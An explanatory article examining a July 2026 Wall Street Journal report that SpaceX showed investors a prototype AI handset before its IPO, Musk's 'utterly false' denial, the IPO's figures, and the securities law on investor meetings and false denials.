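# The Wall Street Journal's report of a SpaceX AI device and Elon Musk's denial, July 2026

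## SpaceX, xAI and the June 2026 stock market listing

On July 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had shown some investors a prototype of a handheld AI device before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Musk answered "utterly false" the same day on X, the social network that SpaceX owns, and gave no detail. SpaceX shares had been trading on the Nasdaq since June 12, but accounts of the episode often describe the IPO as still to come, or date the denial to July 2. Even SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX showed investors an AI device before IPO; Musk denies it* (2026), published on the evening of the report, calls the IPO "planned" in its first sentence and describes it as completed near the end.

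### What SpaceX sold by mid-2026

By mid-2026, rockets brought in the least revenue of SpaceX's three businesses. SpaceX (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $7.8 billion, of which launches and spacecraft made up $962 million, about an eighth. The company flew 38 rockets that quarter, 10 of them for customers. The other 28 were its own flights, mostly to launch Starlink satellites.

SpaceX's profit came from Starlink, which provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. Starlink had 12 million subscribers at the end of June, who paid an average of $66 a month. The connectivity business as a whole took in $4.3 billion and made an operating profit of $1.7 billion, while the other two businesses lost money. Starlink customers need a terminal to connect to the satellites, which SpaceX develops itself. The company therefore already had some experience making household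 hardware, though an internet terminal is very different from a pocket-sized device.

The AI business took in $2.6 billion in the quarter, mostly by renting out part of the computing power in SpaceX's very large data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. New rental contracts alone added $1.6 billion. The business also includes X, whose advertising earned $367 million, but its best-known product is Grok, a family of AI models that the public mostly uses as a chatbot. One of the data center tenants is Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus dated June 3, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, although after the first three months either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

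Grok's features had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026. SpaceX counts these users by their visits through web browsers and mobile apps, which run mostly on phones and computers made by other companies.

### How xAI and X came to SpaceX

SpaceX acquired Grok and X in two steps. On March 28, 2025, xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023, bought X. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) reports Musk's valuations of $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X, or $45 billion for X before subtracting its debt. SpaceX then bought xAI, including X, on February 2, 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, put SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

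Investors in xAI received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of their own, as GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal* reported, and some executives could take $75.46 per xAI share in cash instead. Those terms value one SpaceX share at about $527, or about $105 after the five-for-one split in May. The IPO price in June was $135, a paper gain of 28% in four months. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of both mergers, so neither merger price was negotiated between independent parties.

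Not every investor liked the merged company. xAI was losing a great deal of money, and Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* repeated a remark by Michael Sobel, president of the investment firm Scenic Management, that a "clean SpaceX IPO" would have excited everyone, whereas a bundle of merged companies left people interested but hesitant. SpaceX therefore had a reason to show investors something appealing from its AI business before the listing, and a device that ran Grok might have served that purpose. This makes the Journal's story easier to believe but doesn't confirm it.

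### The IPO

SpaceX sent a confidential draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on March 30 and filed publicly on May 20, according to the National Law Review. Fortune's *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO* (2026) explained that the confidential stage lets a company revise the document in response to the SEC's comments before outsiders see it. SpaceX set the price at $135 a share on June 11, and trading began the next day under the ticker SPCX.

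SpaceX's IPO was the largest on record by a wide margin. The previous record holder, the oil company Saudi Aramco, raised $29.4 billion in 2019, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). SpaceX's usual valuation figure of about $1.77 trillion is the IPO price multiplied by all of its roughly 13.1 billion shares. The public bought less than 5% of those shares, and Musk kept about 82% of the votes. The shares rose 19% on the first day, taking the company's valuation past $2 trillion, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO raises US$85.7 billion as underwriters exercise greenshoe option*.

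Some sources give the amount raised in the sale as $75 billion and others as $85.7 billion. Two things explain the gap, and the first is extra shares. SpaceX initially sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion. The banks that ran the sale also had an option, called a greenshoe, to buy 83,333,333 more at the same price. This option helps banks steady the share price in the first weeks of trading. They used all of it, which raised the total to $86.25 billion.

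The other is fees. The banks' discount was $500 million, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*, a blog post that reproduces the cover of the final prospectus. The company also had other expenses. The banks took no discount on the extra shares, so the cost is about the same with or without them.

| | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| First 555.6 million shares | $75.0 billion | $74.4 billion |
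| With the 83.3 million extra shares | $86.25 billion | $85.7 billion |

SpaceX caused some of the confusion by describing the $85.7 billion in two ways. Its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) calls the sum gross proceeds, meaning before fees, while its August results call it net. The August description is correct, since the number of shares times the price comes to more than $86 billion, and SpaceX had already forecast $85.7 billion after fees in its June 3 prospectus. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) reports that the total rose from $75 billion to $85.7 billion, but the first figure is before fees and the second is after.

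### Meeting investors before an IPO

The Journal reported that the showing took place before the IPO, so the relevant rules are those on what a company may do with investors at that stage and what record it must leave.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally may not offer shares to investors until it has filed a registration statement. Breaking this rule is known as "gun jumping". In 2012 Congress made an exception that let smaller companies "test the waters" by sounding out big investors first. SpaceX, with revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, was far too big for that exception. But in September 2019 the SEC adopted Rule 163B, which opened the practice to companies of every size, according to Winston & Strawn's *New SEC Rule Allows All Companies to “Test the Waters”* (2019). The meetings can take place before or after the company files its registration statement. Only "qualified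 institutional buyers" and "institutional accredited investors" may attend, which excludes individuals regardless of their wealth.

The rule covers both spoken and written communications, as Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts New "Test the Waters" Rule* notes, and does not list permitted topics. Companies may show investors slides about future plans and, presumably, a prototype. These communications count as offers of securities, according to National Law Review's *SEC Adopts New Rule Allowing All Issuers to Test the Waters*, so the law against misleading investors applies to them. An executive who showed a prototype would have had good reason to add that it might never go on sale.

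Such meetings leave little record, since the company does not have to file anything about them or even print a standard warning on its slides. Pillsbury's *SEC adopts Rule 163B permitting all issuers to test the waters* describes them as confidential and free of commitment. Regulation FD restricts companies that already report to the public from sharing important information with only selected investors, but SpaceX was not yet such a company in the spring. The SEC has since released its letters to SpaceX about the registration statement, according to Usvyatsky and McKenna, who compared drafts of the prospectus in the newsletter *Deep Quarry*. Those letters concern what the company wrote in its filings, not what its executives told investors in meetings.

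In the public part of the sale, by contrast, SpaceX opened a website on June 4 with an investor presentation, a factsheet and a video. It filed screenshots of the site with the SEC as its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), which anyone can read.

SpaceX had plenty of private occasions to show a device, if press reports from the spring are right. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Plans April Investor Briefings as IPO Questions Swirl* (2026) reported that in late March the company told prospective investors to expect testing-the-waters meetings after Easter. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Plans Site Visits for Large Investors as Mega-IPO Nears* (2026) reported that in mid-April it was planning to fly possible large shareholders, such as sovereign wealth funds, to its sites in California and Texas. Cyprus Mail's *SpaceX hosts secretive analyst briefings ahead of record breaking IPO* (2026) reported that on April 21 it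 began three days of closed-door meetings with analysts at its Texas launch site and its Tennessee data center. All three reports, like the Journal's, rely on unnamed sources.

The lack of a filed record of any demonstration is therefore little evidence of whether SpaceX showed anyone a device, because one would expect no such record either way.

### Prototypes, AI devices and phones that reach satellites

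A prototype is an early version of a product, made to test or show an idea rather than to be sold. It can be anything from an empty case that shows only size and shape to a working device, and many prototypes never become products.

A dedicated AI device is a gadget built mainly to provide an AI assistant, unlike a general smartphone with an AI app. The Humane AI Pin, a $700 wearable, and the Rabbit R1, a cheaper handheld, are earlier examples. Some designs run the AI model on the gadget's own chip (on-device inference), while others send each request to a data center.

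A satellite can act as a cell tower for ordinary phones if it flies low enough to pick up their weak signals and uses spectrum (licensed radio frequencies) that they can already handle. SpaceX's service of this kind, Starlink Mobile, doesn't require a SpaceX handset. In March 2026 it used about 650 satellites to carry texts, light data and calls through apps such as WhatsApp for some 7.4 million devices a month. AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026) quotes Musk's statement announcing the merger, which lists "direct-to-mobile device communications" among the combined company's strengths. The phrase refers to this satellite service, not to a new device.

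### Timeline, February to December 2026

- February 2: SpaceX buys xAI, and X with it.
- March 30: SpaceX sends the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement.
- April 21: Three days of closed-door meetings with analysts begin in Texas.
- May 4: SpaceX splits each of its shares into five.
- May 20: SpaceX files its registration statement publicly.
- June 4: SpaceX opens its public IPO website.
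- June 11: SpaceX prices its shares at $135.
- June 12: Trading begins on Nasdaq.
- June 15: The IPO closes, with the extra shares included.
- June 26: SpaceX completes a $25 billion bond sale.
- July 1: The Journal publishes its report, and Musk denies it.
- August 4: SpaceX publishes its first quarterly results as a listed company.
- August 6: A ban on sales of hundreds of millions of insiders' shares ends, by the date in SiliconANGLE (2026).
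- Early December: The Journal's story is still the only known original source for the device.

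## What the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said

The Journal attributed its account to "people familiar with the matter", whom it did not name. The article is for subscribers, so most people know it through other outlets' reports. MacRumors' *Elon Musk's SpaceX Showed Off Prototype AI Device* (2026) quotes several of the Journal's phrases. TechSpot, a technology news site, and PYMNTS's *SpaceX Investors Get Preview of Musk's AI Handset* (2026) paraphrase the story closely, and PYMNTS is the most careful about which sources said what. These reports are a good guide to the Journal's claims, although a paraphrase can easily lose a qualification.

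### The claims and who made them

The Journal described a "handset-like device designed to reshape how humans interact with artificial intelligence", as quoted by MacRumors. Most of the details came from the unnamed sources. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX reportedly showed investors an AI device prototype* (2026), the warnings that the project was at an early stage were originally SpaceX's own warnings to investors.

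| Claim | Who made it, according to the retellings | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| The device looks like a phone handset | The Journal, in its own words, from people familiar with the matter | Its size, and whether it makes calls |
| It is slimmer than an iPhone | People familiar with the matter | Which iPhone |
| It has its own operating system | "Some of the sources" (PYMNTS) | Whether SpaceX wrote it from scratch or adapted Android |
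| It uses xAI technology | "Some of the sources" (PYMNTS) | Which technology |
| It has a Qualcomm Snapdragon chip | People familiar with the matter | Which Snapdragon chip |
| SpaceX showed it to some investors and other stakeholders before the IPO | People familiar with the matter | When, where and to how many people |
| The design could change, and the device might never go on sale | SpaceX, speaking to investors | Who at SpaceX said so |

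If PYMNTS kept the Journal's wording, the phrase "some of the sources" implies that the Journal spoke to at least three people, because at least two mentioned the operating system and at least one didn't. Those who didn't mention it may not have known about it, and didn't necessarily disagree.

The retellings differ on whether the prototype worked. PYMNTS, TechSpot and eWeek's *SpaceX AI Phone?* (2026) write that SpaceX designed it to run its own operating system, whereas MacRumors and The Next Web write that it runs one. "Designed to run" is probably closer to the Journal's wording, since three outlets are unlikely to have chosen such cautious language independently. The phrase could also describe a nonworking model, so it leaves open whether investors saw a working device.

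According to MacRumors, the Journal also reported that some investors in SpaceX and Tesla had heard that Musk "has long envisioned" a device that would serve as a platform for technology from Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Other outlets' accounts of the report don't include who told the investors this, or when. Musk could have wanted such a device for years without anyone building a prototype, so the claim only slightly supports the rest of the story.

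### What the Journal left out

The retellings contain no photograph or drawing of the device. MacRumors illustrated its article with a rocket, and eWeek used ChatGPT to make a picture of a spacecraft capsule on a workbench. If the Journal had published a picture of the prototype, these outlets would probably have used or described it.

The retellings also give no product name, price or launch date. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX AI Device Report as Starlink Strategy Questions Grow* (2026) lists all three as unconfirmed, along with a carrier plan and a specification sheet.

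It is also unclear what the device would do. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk categorically denies SpaceX is making an AI device* (2026) notes that the Journal did not explain what the xAI technology was or how it fitted into the operating system. It might have been Grok running in a data center, as in the phone app, or a smaller model running on the device itself. The chip doesn't show which, because Qualcomm sells Snapdragon processors for phones, laptops, watches and headsets, many of which can run AI models locally or use ones in a data center.

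The retellings also don't show how the device would connect to a network, and the prototype might have used only Wi-Fi. TechSpot and The Next Web both discuss a connection through Starlink's satellites, but they offer the idea as their own reasoning, not as something the Journal's sources said.

The demonstration reportedly took place before the IPO, at an unspecified date and place. Android Authority's *Elon Musk denies reports of SpaceX building a handheld AI device* (2026) puts it "just before" the IPO, and TechRepublic ties it to the roadshow, the series of presentations in which a company markets its shares shortly before selling them, but neither gives a basis. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Forces Investors to Bet on Musk’s Entangled AI Empire* (2026) describes SpaceX courting investors around that time with an event at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters in the first week of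 June and a roadshow video of nearly 18 minutes on topics such as data centers in orbit and asteroid mining. No known account of the device connects it with the event or the video.

It is just as unclear who the audience was. Tom's Hardware describes it as "a small group of investors", while *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX Secretly Showed Investors a Slimmer-Than-iPhone AI Device* (Saleem, 2026) describes it as "a select group of investors and other stakeholders". The investors could have been possible buyers of IPO shares, or people who had owned SpaceX stock for years while the company was private. "Stakeholders" could mean almost anyone with an interest in the company, including employees, suppliers and banks. The showing may therefore not have taken place at one of the IPO briefings that the press reported in the spring.

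### Requests for comment

TechSpot reported that SpaceX and Qualcomm did not respond to requests for comment. It doesn't specify who made the requests, but they probably came from the Journal, whose story TechSpot follows closely. PYMNTS also asked SpaceX for comment and had received no reply when it published on July 2. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX had made no public comment apart from Musk's post by the evening of July 1.

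Not much follows from this silence, because companies often ignore questions about unreleased products, whether or not the products exist. Qualcomm's silence is slightly more informative, because a chipmaker that had nothing to do with the device could easily have said so. But chipmakers tend not to discuss their customers' plans, and SpaceX could have built a prototype around a Snapdragon development kit without Qualcomm knowing what it was for.

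The Journal does not appear to have corrected, updated or publicly defended the story since. In 2022, after Musk denied a Journal report about his private life, the paper said it was "confident in our sourcing", according to Fox Business' *WSJ stands by report of Elon Musk affair with Google co-founder's wife*.

The lack of a correction only weakly supports the device story, because newspapers correct articles when they learn of a mistake, and Musk's two-word reply did not identify one. The lack of a public defense is equally weak evidence against the story, since newspapers often defend their reporting publicly only when other reporters ask for a statement.

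### What unnamed sources can establish

The Journal's sources had good reason to stay anonymous. Meetings with investors before an IPO are usually confidential, and anyone who talked about one might lose a job or future access to the company. Their anonymity therefore doesn't suggest that the story is wrong.

Because the sources are unnamed, readers depend on the Journal's judgment. The reporters know who the sources are and can ask how each one learned about the device, check who attended which meeting, and ask to see a photograph or a slide. Readers don't know whether the reporters did any of this or what they found. No retelling of the report mentions a document or a reporter who saw the device.

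The Journal has a strong record of reporting on Musk. Its staff won the 2025 Pulitzer Prize for national reporting for their coverage of him, including his private conversations with Vladimir Putin. Reporters can hardly learn of such conversations without well-placed sources. This makes it more likely that the Journal also had good sources for the device, but the prize was for other stories, and a newspaper with excellent sources can still get something wrong.

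Knowing how many sources the Journal had would also help. No retelling of its story gives a number, and "three or more" is only an inference from PYMNTS's wording. According to PhoneArena, Reuters cited three sources when it reported in February 2026 that SpaceX was developing a mobile device.

Even if the number of sources were known, several would be better than one only if they learned of the device separately. For example, if any one source has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that three sources with independent knowledge are all wrong is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three are repeating what the same investor told them, the chance is still at least 20%, because they are all wrong whenever that investor is. The phrase "people familiar with the matter" could describe either group.

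Whether the sources saw the device themselves also matters, though more for some claims than for others. Anyone in the room could see that the prototype was thin, but not which chip was inside or, unless somebody switched it on, its operating system. For those details even an eyewitness probably relied on what SpaceX said. An investor could therefore give the Journal an accurate account of a presentation in which SpaceX exaggerated.

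Finally, readers can't tell what the sources stood to gain. A shareholder might hope that news of an exciting product would lift the share price. An employee might want to build support for a project, or to embarrass a manager who had dropped it. The warning that the device might never go on sale is weak evidence against the first motive, since someone trying to lift the share price had reason to leave it out. The warning also fits the liability rules for such meetings, but a well-informed person could have invented it, so it makes the story only slightly more credible.

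The Gadgeteer's *Don't Call It a Phone* notes that The Verge, Forbes, TechCrunch and others followed up the story, but that all relied on the Journal's unnamed sources and none confirmed the device.

### Showing a device and planning to sell one

According to the retellings, the Journal's sources said that SpaceX had shown investors a prototype and told them that the company might not sell it.

Either claim could be true without the other. SpaceX could have shown investors a thin case with a chip in it to help them picture a future business, with no plan to manufacture anything. Engadget's *Report suggests SpaceX is testing a handheld AI device* (2026) suggests that SpaceX may have shown off the device to excite investors rather than to signal a new direction. SpaceX could also have been planning a device that it never showed to an investor.

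Several retellings combine the two claims. SiliconANGLE describes the device as "designed as a consumer product". Saleem writes that xAI is "reportedly preparing" a device to compete with the hardware OpenAI is developing. A reader of either article could easily conclude that the Journal had reported that a product was coming.

The Next Web suggests two explanations for the conflict between the Journal's report and Musk's denial. Either the sources are wrong, or SpaceX is backing away from a project that it pitched to investors only weeks earlier. The second explanation assumes that SpaceX had a serious project. If it had only shown investors a mock-up to illustrate an idea, the sources could be right about the meeting even though SpaceX had nothing to cancel.

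The two claims also need different evidence. One investor speaking on the record, or one slide from the presentation, would be strong evidence that the showing took place. A plan to sell millions of devices would involve suppliers, regulators and many new staff, so it would be much harder to hide. A lack of any trace of such preparations would be a reason to doubt that SpaceX was about to launch a product, but little reason to doubt that it showed a few investors a prototype.

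## Musk's denial and what it covers

Musk's whole response was "Utterly false", which he posted on X at 2:31 pm Eastern time on July 1, 2026. The time comes from the post's ID number, which appears in Android Authority's link to the post. X generates these numbers partly from the time of posting.

The press reports are consistent with this time. Saleem was already writing about the denial at 3:54 pm. At 4:20 pm, Engadget added an update saying that Musk had replied in the minutes since its article appeared. The reply was nearly two hours old by then, so Engadget probably noticed it late. None of the reports gives the hour the Journal published its story, but Saleem wrote that it had come out "just a short while back", which suggests that Musk answered within a few hours at most.

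Time zones explain some of the later confusion about the date. When Musk posted his denial, it was 12:01 am on July 2 in India and 3:31 am in Japan, and X shows each reader the local time. Many outlets also covered the denial on July 2, so readers could easily mistake an article's date for the date of the denial. TechRepublic dates the Journal's story to July 2, a day after Musk denied it.

### What Musk was replying to

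Musk was answering another user's post about the story. He did not reply to the Journal or link to its article. By noon the next day, Android Authority was describing the other user's post as "now-deleted". The Gadgeteer says the post summarized the Journal's story, but no known account quotes it, so nobody can check exactly which statement Musk was calling false.

The best clue to what Musk was denying is in Saleem's article, which embeds a post by Sawyer Merritt, who shares news about Musk's companies. Merritt presented "Utterly false" as Musk's comment on the Journal's report that SpaceX had developed a prototype of a handset-like device. Musk can't have been answering Merritt's post, because its ID shows that it went up at 2:43 pm, twelve minutes after Musk's reply. But Merritt had probably seen the post that Musk was answering. If that post used similar words, Musk was denying that SpaceX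 had developed such a device at all, not just that investors had seen it.

The deleted post might also have claimed more than the Journal did. Several news articles made the story sound like an upcoming product launch, and a short post could have gone further. If it said that SpaceX was about to release a phone, for example, Musk could have truthfully denied it without contradicting the Journal.

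### What "utterly false" could mean

There are at least five ways to read the denial, and they conflict with different parts of the Journal's story.

| What Musk may have meant | What it contradicts in the Journal's story | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| No such object exists | The prototype, its features and the showing | That Musk has long wanted such a device |
| The object exists, but SpaceX didn't show it to investors | The showing, and the warnings that SpaceX reportedly gave with it | The prototype and its features |
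| SpaceX showed investors something, but the Journal described it wrongly | One or more of the slim shape, the operating system, the xAI technology and the Snapdragon chip | The showing, and a prototype of some kind |
| The device isn't a phone | Nothing, since the Journal called it "handset-like" | The whole story |
| The device isn't a planned product | Nothing, since the Journal reported that it might never go on sale | The whole story |

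Tom's Hardware concludes from the denial that SpaceX is not developing a smartphone-like device. The Gadgeteer reads the denial more narrowly and argues that it and the report can both be true, because the sources said that SpaceX had shown a prototype and, in its account, Musk said that it was "not a real product". That explanation is possible, but it depends on a phrase that Musk didn't write.

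The broad reading is the more natural one. "Utterly" would be an odd word to use if Musk objected only to the name of a chip. He has also had five months to correct the many headlines saying that he denied the Journal's report, and he doesn't appear to have done so. If he had meant only that the device wasn't a phone, he could have said so, much as he did in February when he wrote that SpaceX was "not developing a phone".

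Musk's denial is unlikely to be an honest mistake, because he runs SpaceX and would almost certainly have known about a new device the company was showing to investors before its IPO. So if the Journal's account of the showing is right, either Musk was answering some other claim in the deleted post, or his denial was untrue.

Musk would have had a motive to deny the story even if it were true. Saleem points out that if SpaceX were trying to catch up with OpenAI's plans for consumer devices, it would presumably want to hide this from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and an old adversary of Musk's. Tom's Hardware suggests that no chief executive likes to admit to tough competition before an IPO, but SpaceX had completed its IPO more than two weeks earlier. The motive for secrecy doesn't show that the denial was untrue, because Musk had an equally good reason to deny a false story.

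Musk's July 1 denial was two words long. As of early December 2026, neither he nor SpaceX is known to have said which part of the report was false.

### The law on false denials

Musk made the denial as chief executive of a company whose shares had been trading for less than three weeks. Knowingly making a false denial might have broken securities law, so some readers may find his denial more believable. How much more depends on how likely a false denial of this kind is to be punished.

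The main US rule is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It forbids anyone to make an untrue statement of a "material" fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, or to omit a material fact that listeners need to avoid being misled. The rule covers informal remarks as well as official filings, so a chief executive's two-word post can break it.

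A statement is securities fraud only if it is false, the fact is material, and the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Shareholders who sue for damages must also show that they relied on the statement and that it caused them a loss.

The rule doesn't generally require a company to answer rumors. Nasdaq asks its listed companies to clear up some rumors that affect trading, but a company can often say nothing or decline to comment. Either would have been safer for Musk than denying the report, whether or not it was true.

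Musk's denial would be hard to prove false even with the prototype in evidence. His lawyer could argue that he was denying a phone or a product launch, and the other side would need to recover the deleted post to show otherwise.

### Would a secret prototype be material?

The leading case on denials is *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. In 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it had been talking to Combustion Engineering since 1976. In December 1978 Basic's board approved Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued because they had missed the higher price.

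The Court said that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. This standard is hard to apply to an event that may never happen, such as a merger still under discussion, so for those cases the Court adopted a test that weighs the event's probability against its size relative to the company as a whole. It then sent the case back to the lower courts to apply the test to Basic's denials.

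The appeals court had reasoned that a company's false denial makes even unimportant merger talks material. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning too, holding that a false statement about an insignificant fact doesn't break the rule.

SpaceX's reported warnings to investors suggest that the reported device was unlikely to succeed. Few products, even successful ones, could make a visible difference to a company worth about $1.77 trillion.

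To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the device had a 5% chance of success, and success would add $50 billion to SpaceX's value. Knowing about the project would then be worth $2.5 billion, which is 0.14% of SpaceX's value, or about 19 cents on a $135 share. If the device instead had a 20% chance of adding $100 billion, the knowledge would be worth $20 billion, or 1.1% of the company.

Courts have no fixed percentage at which a fact becomes material. For errors in financial statements, accountants often start from 5%, although the SEC's staff has warned against relying on that figure alone. Under a 5% threshold, a device with a 5% chance of success would be material only if success were worth at least as much as all of SpaceX.

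In *Basic*, by contrast, both factors could be large. Being bought is about the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so even a modest chance of a merger may matter to its shareholders. The Court also listed signs that a merger is becoming likely, such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers. For a device, the equivalents might be a production budget, a factory contract or a board-approved launch date. The retellings of the Journal's story mention nothing like this.

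On the other hand, if SpaceX showed the prototype to investors while trying to sell them shares, it presumably thought they would care. A successful device could also change the economics of Grok. Engadget notes that SpaceX has to give Apple a cut of subscriptions sold through the iPhone and must follow the rules of other companies' app stores. A lawyer could argue that a way around Apple and Google would be worth far more than the hardware.

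This argument raises the possible size of the event but not its probability, which would still be low for a prototype that SpaceX might abandon. A court could therefore easily find the denial immaterial, even if it was completely untrue.

It would also be hard to find shareholders who had lost money. A false denial of good news tends to hold a share price down, so it harms shareholders who sell before the truth comes out, as in *Basic*. Those sellers would have to show that SpaceX's shares were worth more because of the prototype, which is the same problem.

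### The "funding secured" case

A similar case arose in 2018 over a much more important statement by Musk. On August 7, he wrote on Twitter (now X): "Am considering taking Tesla private at $420. Funding secured." Tesla's shares closed about 11% higher that day. Less than three weeks later, he announced that Tesla would stay public.

The SEC sued Musk in September 2018, alleging that he had not agreed the main terms of a deal, including the price, with any source of funding. He settled within days, without admitting or denying the allegations. He and Tesla paid $20 million each, and he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years but remained chief executive. He also agreed to let Tesla review some of his posts about the company before he published them, but this condition would not have covered a post about a SpaceX device.

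Shareholders sued separately for their losses. Before the trial, Judge Edward Chen ruled that the statement about funding was untrue and that Musk had been reckless in making it. He left the jury to decide whether it was material and whether it had caused the shareholders' losses. On February 3, 2023, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found Musk and Tesla not liable. The jurors didn't give their reasons, so we can't tell from the verdict whether they thought the statement was immaterial.

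The buyout claim was a much easier basis for a lawsuit than the denial of the device would be. It included a price, it concerned the future of the entire company, and the shares jumped within hours. "Utterly false" contains no specific facts and concerns a prototype that might have come to nothing. Shareholders could not win damages over "funding secured", even though a judge had ruled that it was untrue and reckless, so they would have little hope of winning them over the denial.

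The SEC is the greater risk, because it doesn't have to prove that investors relied on a statement or lost money. But it would have to prove that the statement was material, and the $20 million Musk paid in 2018 was a tiny part of his fortune even then. His legal exposure is therefore only a weak reason to believe the denial.

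## What Musk had said about phones, and how his earlier denials turned out

Musk had talked publicly about phones for more than three years before he denied the Journal's story. Until late 2024, he mostly said he would make a phone only if Apple and Google forced him to. In 2025, he began describing a different kind of device, built around AI, which is closer to the one the Journal reported.

### A phone as a last resort

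The idea of a Musk phone came up in November 2022, a month after Musk bought Twitter. He was in a dispute with Apple, and said it had threatened to withhold Twitter from its App Store without explaining why, according to The Washington Times (2022). The conservative commentator Liz Wheeler suggested that he produce his own smartphone if Apple and Google dropped the app. Musk replied that he hoped it would not come to that, but said he would make an "alternative phone" if he had no other choice, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says he'd consider 'alternative phone' if Twitter is booted*.

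Musk met Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, at the end of that month, and the dispute cooled. Nothing more came of the phone, according to Huxiu's *马斯克不造 iPhone，但他想让手机替你赚钱* (2026), a Chinese article that traces his remarks year by year. At a New York Times conference in 2023, he said he saw no real need to make one because little was left to improve in a black rectangle. In June 2024, after Apple announced a partnership with OpenAI, he wrote that he might have to consider making a phone if Apple built "AI spyware" into its system.

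Musk's best-known remark about phones is "The idea of making a phone makes me want to die." He made it on October 18, 2024, at a town hall in Pennsylvania, when a man asked him when the "X phone" was coming. PYMNTS, in July 2026, dated the remark to "last October", which would be October 2025, but *Sorry, wrong number* (O'Rourke, 2024) and VERA Files' *Elon Musk did NOT announce launch of Tesla Phone Pi* (2024) had both quoted it in November 2024. PYMNTS may have copied "last October" from a 2025 article, where it would have been correct.

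Musk added at the town hall that "if we have to make a phone, we will". Early the next month he told the podcaster Joe Rogan, "We're not doing a phone." In the longer transcript in VERA Files, he also said Tesla was unusually well placed to make a phone that didn't run Apple's or Google's software, but that he would do it only if those companies started censoring apps or became gatekeepers "in a really bad way".

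Musk later claimed that something like that had happened. In August 2025 xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI, accusing Apple of favoring ChatGPT over its rivals in the App Store. His 2024 remarks are therefore poor evidence that he would still have refused to make a device in 2026.

Musk may also have been more interested in making a phone than he said publicly. The Journal reported in 2025, according to PYMNTS, that he had considered building a smartphone because he was frustrated with Apple's control over apps. *Apple's Satellite Ambitions Threatened by Elon Musk, Internal Resistance*, by Tilley and Ma, described his attempt in 2022 to get Apple to use Starlink for the iPhone's satellite messages. In the newsletter *Spyglass*, Siegler quotes a passage, apparently from the same article, in which a person with direct knowledge of Musk's thinking says he had discussed having Tesla build a phone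 that would connect through Starlink.

In 2022, Musk found a way around Apple that did not require him to make a phone. According to MacRumors' *Elon Musk Battled Apple Over Satellite Features* (2025), he gave Apple 72 hours to accept his offer and threatened to announce a similar feature himself if it refused. Apple refused, and SpaceX announced a partnership with the carrier T-Mobile two weeks before Apple unveiled the iPhone 14.

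### From phone to "edge node"

In September 2025, shortly after SpaceX agreed to buy about $17 billion of spectrum, Musk asked a podcast audience, "How many of you want a Starlink phone?" The Singju Post's transcript, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025), shows he meant phones made by other companies. Existing handsets couldn't use the new frequencies, so SpaceX was working with manufacturers to add support for them, and he expected the first phones in about two years. "Starlink phone" can therefore mean either a SpaceX handset or another company's handset that works well with Starlink, and headlines rarely make clear which.

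The following month, again on Rogan's podcast, Musk described the phone of the future as "an edge node for AI inference with some radios to connect". An edge node is a device near the user that runs part of the AI while data centers run the rest. In a longer quotation in Wccftech's *Elon Musk’s Vision Of The Future For Smartphones Resembles Plato’s Cave*, Musk said AI on a server would communicate with AI on the device and generate whatever video the user wanted to see. He predicted that operating systems and apps would disappear.

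Musk went further on January 30, 2026. Andrew Côté, founder of a company called Hyperstition, had posted that a "Starlink phone would be so sick", according to VICE's *Is Starlink Really Making a Phone?* (2026). Musk replied that it was "not out of the question at some point", but that it would be very different from current phones and "optimized purely for running max performance/watt neural nets", meaning that it would do as much AI computing as possible for each unit of battery power.

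The reported device resembles this idea only in part.

| | Musk's remarks, October 2025 and January 2026 | The device in the Journal's story |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A screen, audio and some radios | Like a phone handset, slimmer than an iPhone |
| Software | No operating system or apps | Its own operating system |
| AI | As much as possible on the device, working with AI on a server | xAI technology, with no word on where it runs |
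| Chip | Designed purely for neural networks | A Qualcomm Snapdragon |

The differences between the reported device and the one Musk had described are only weak evidence against the story. Musk was talking about a distant future, and engineers usually build early prototypes from parts they can buy. If anything, the differences make the story slightly more credible, because someone who invented a SpaceX device from Musk's public remarks would have had little reason to give it an operating system and an ordinary Qualcomm chip.

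### The "everything app"

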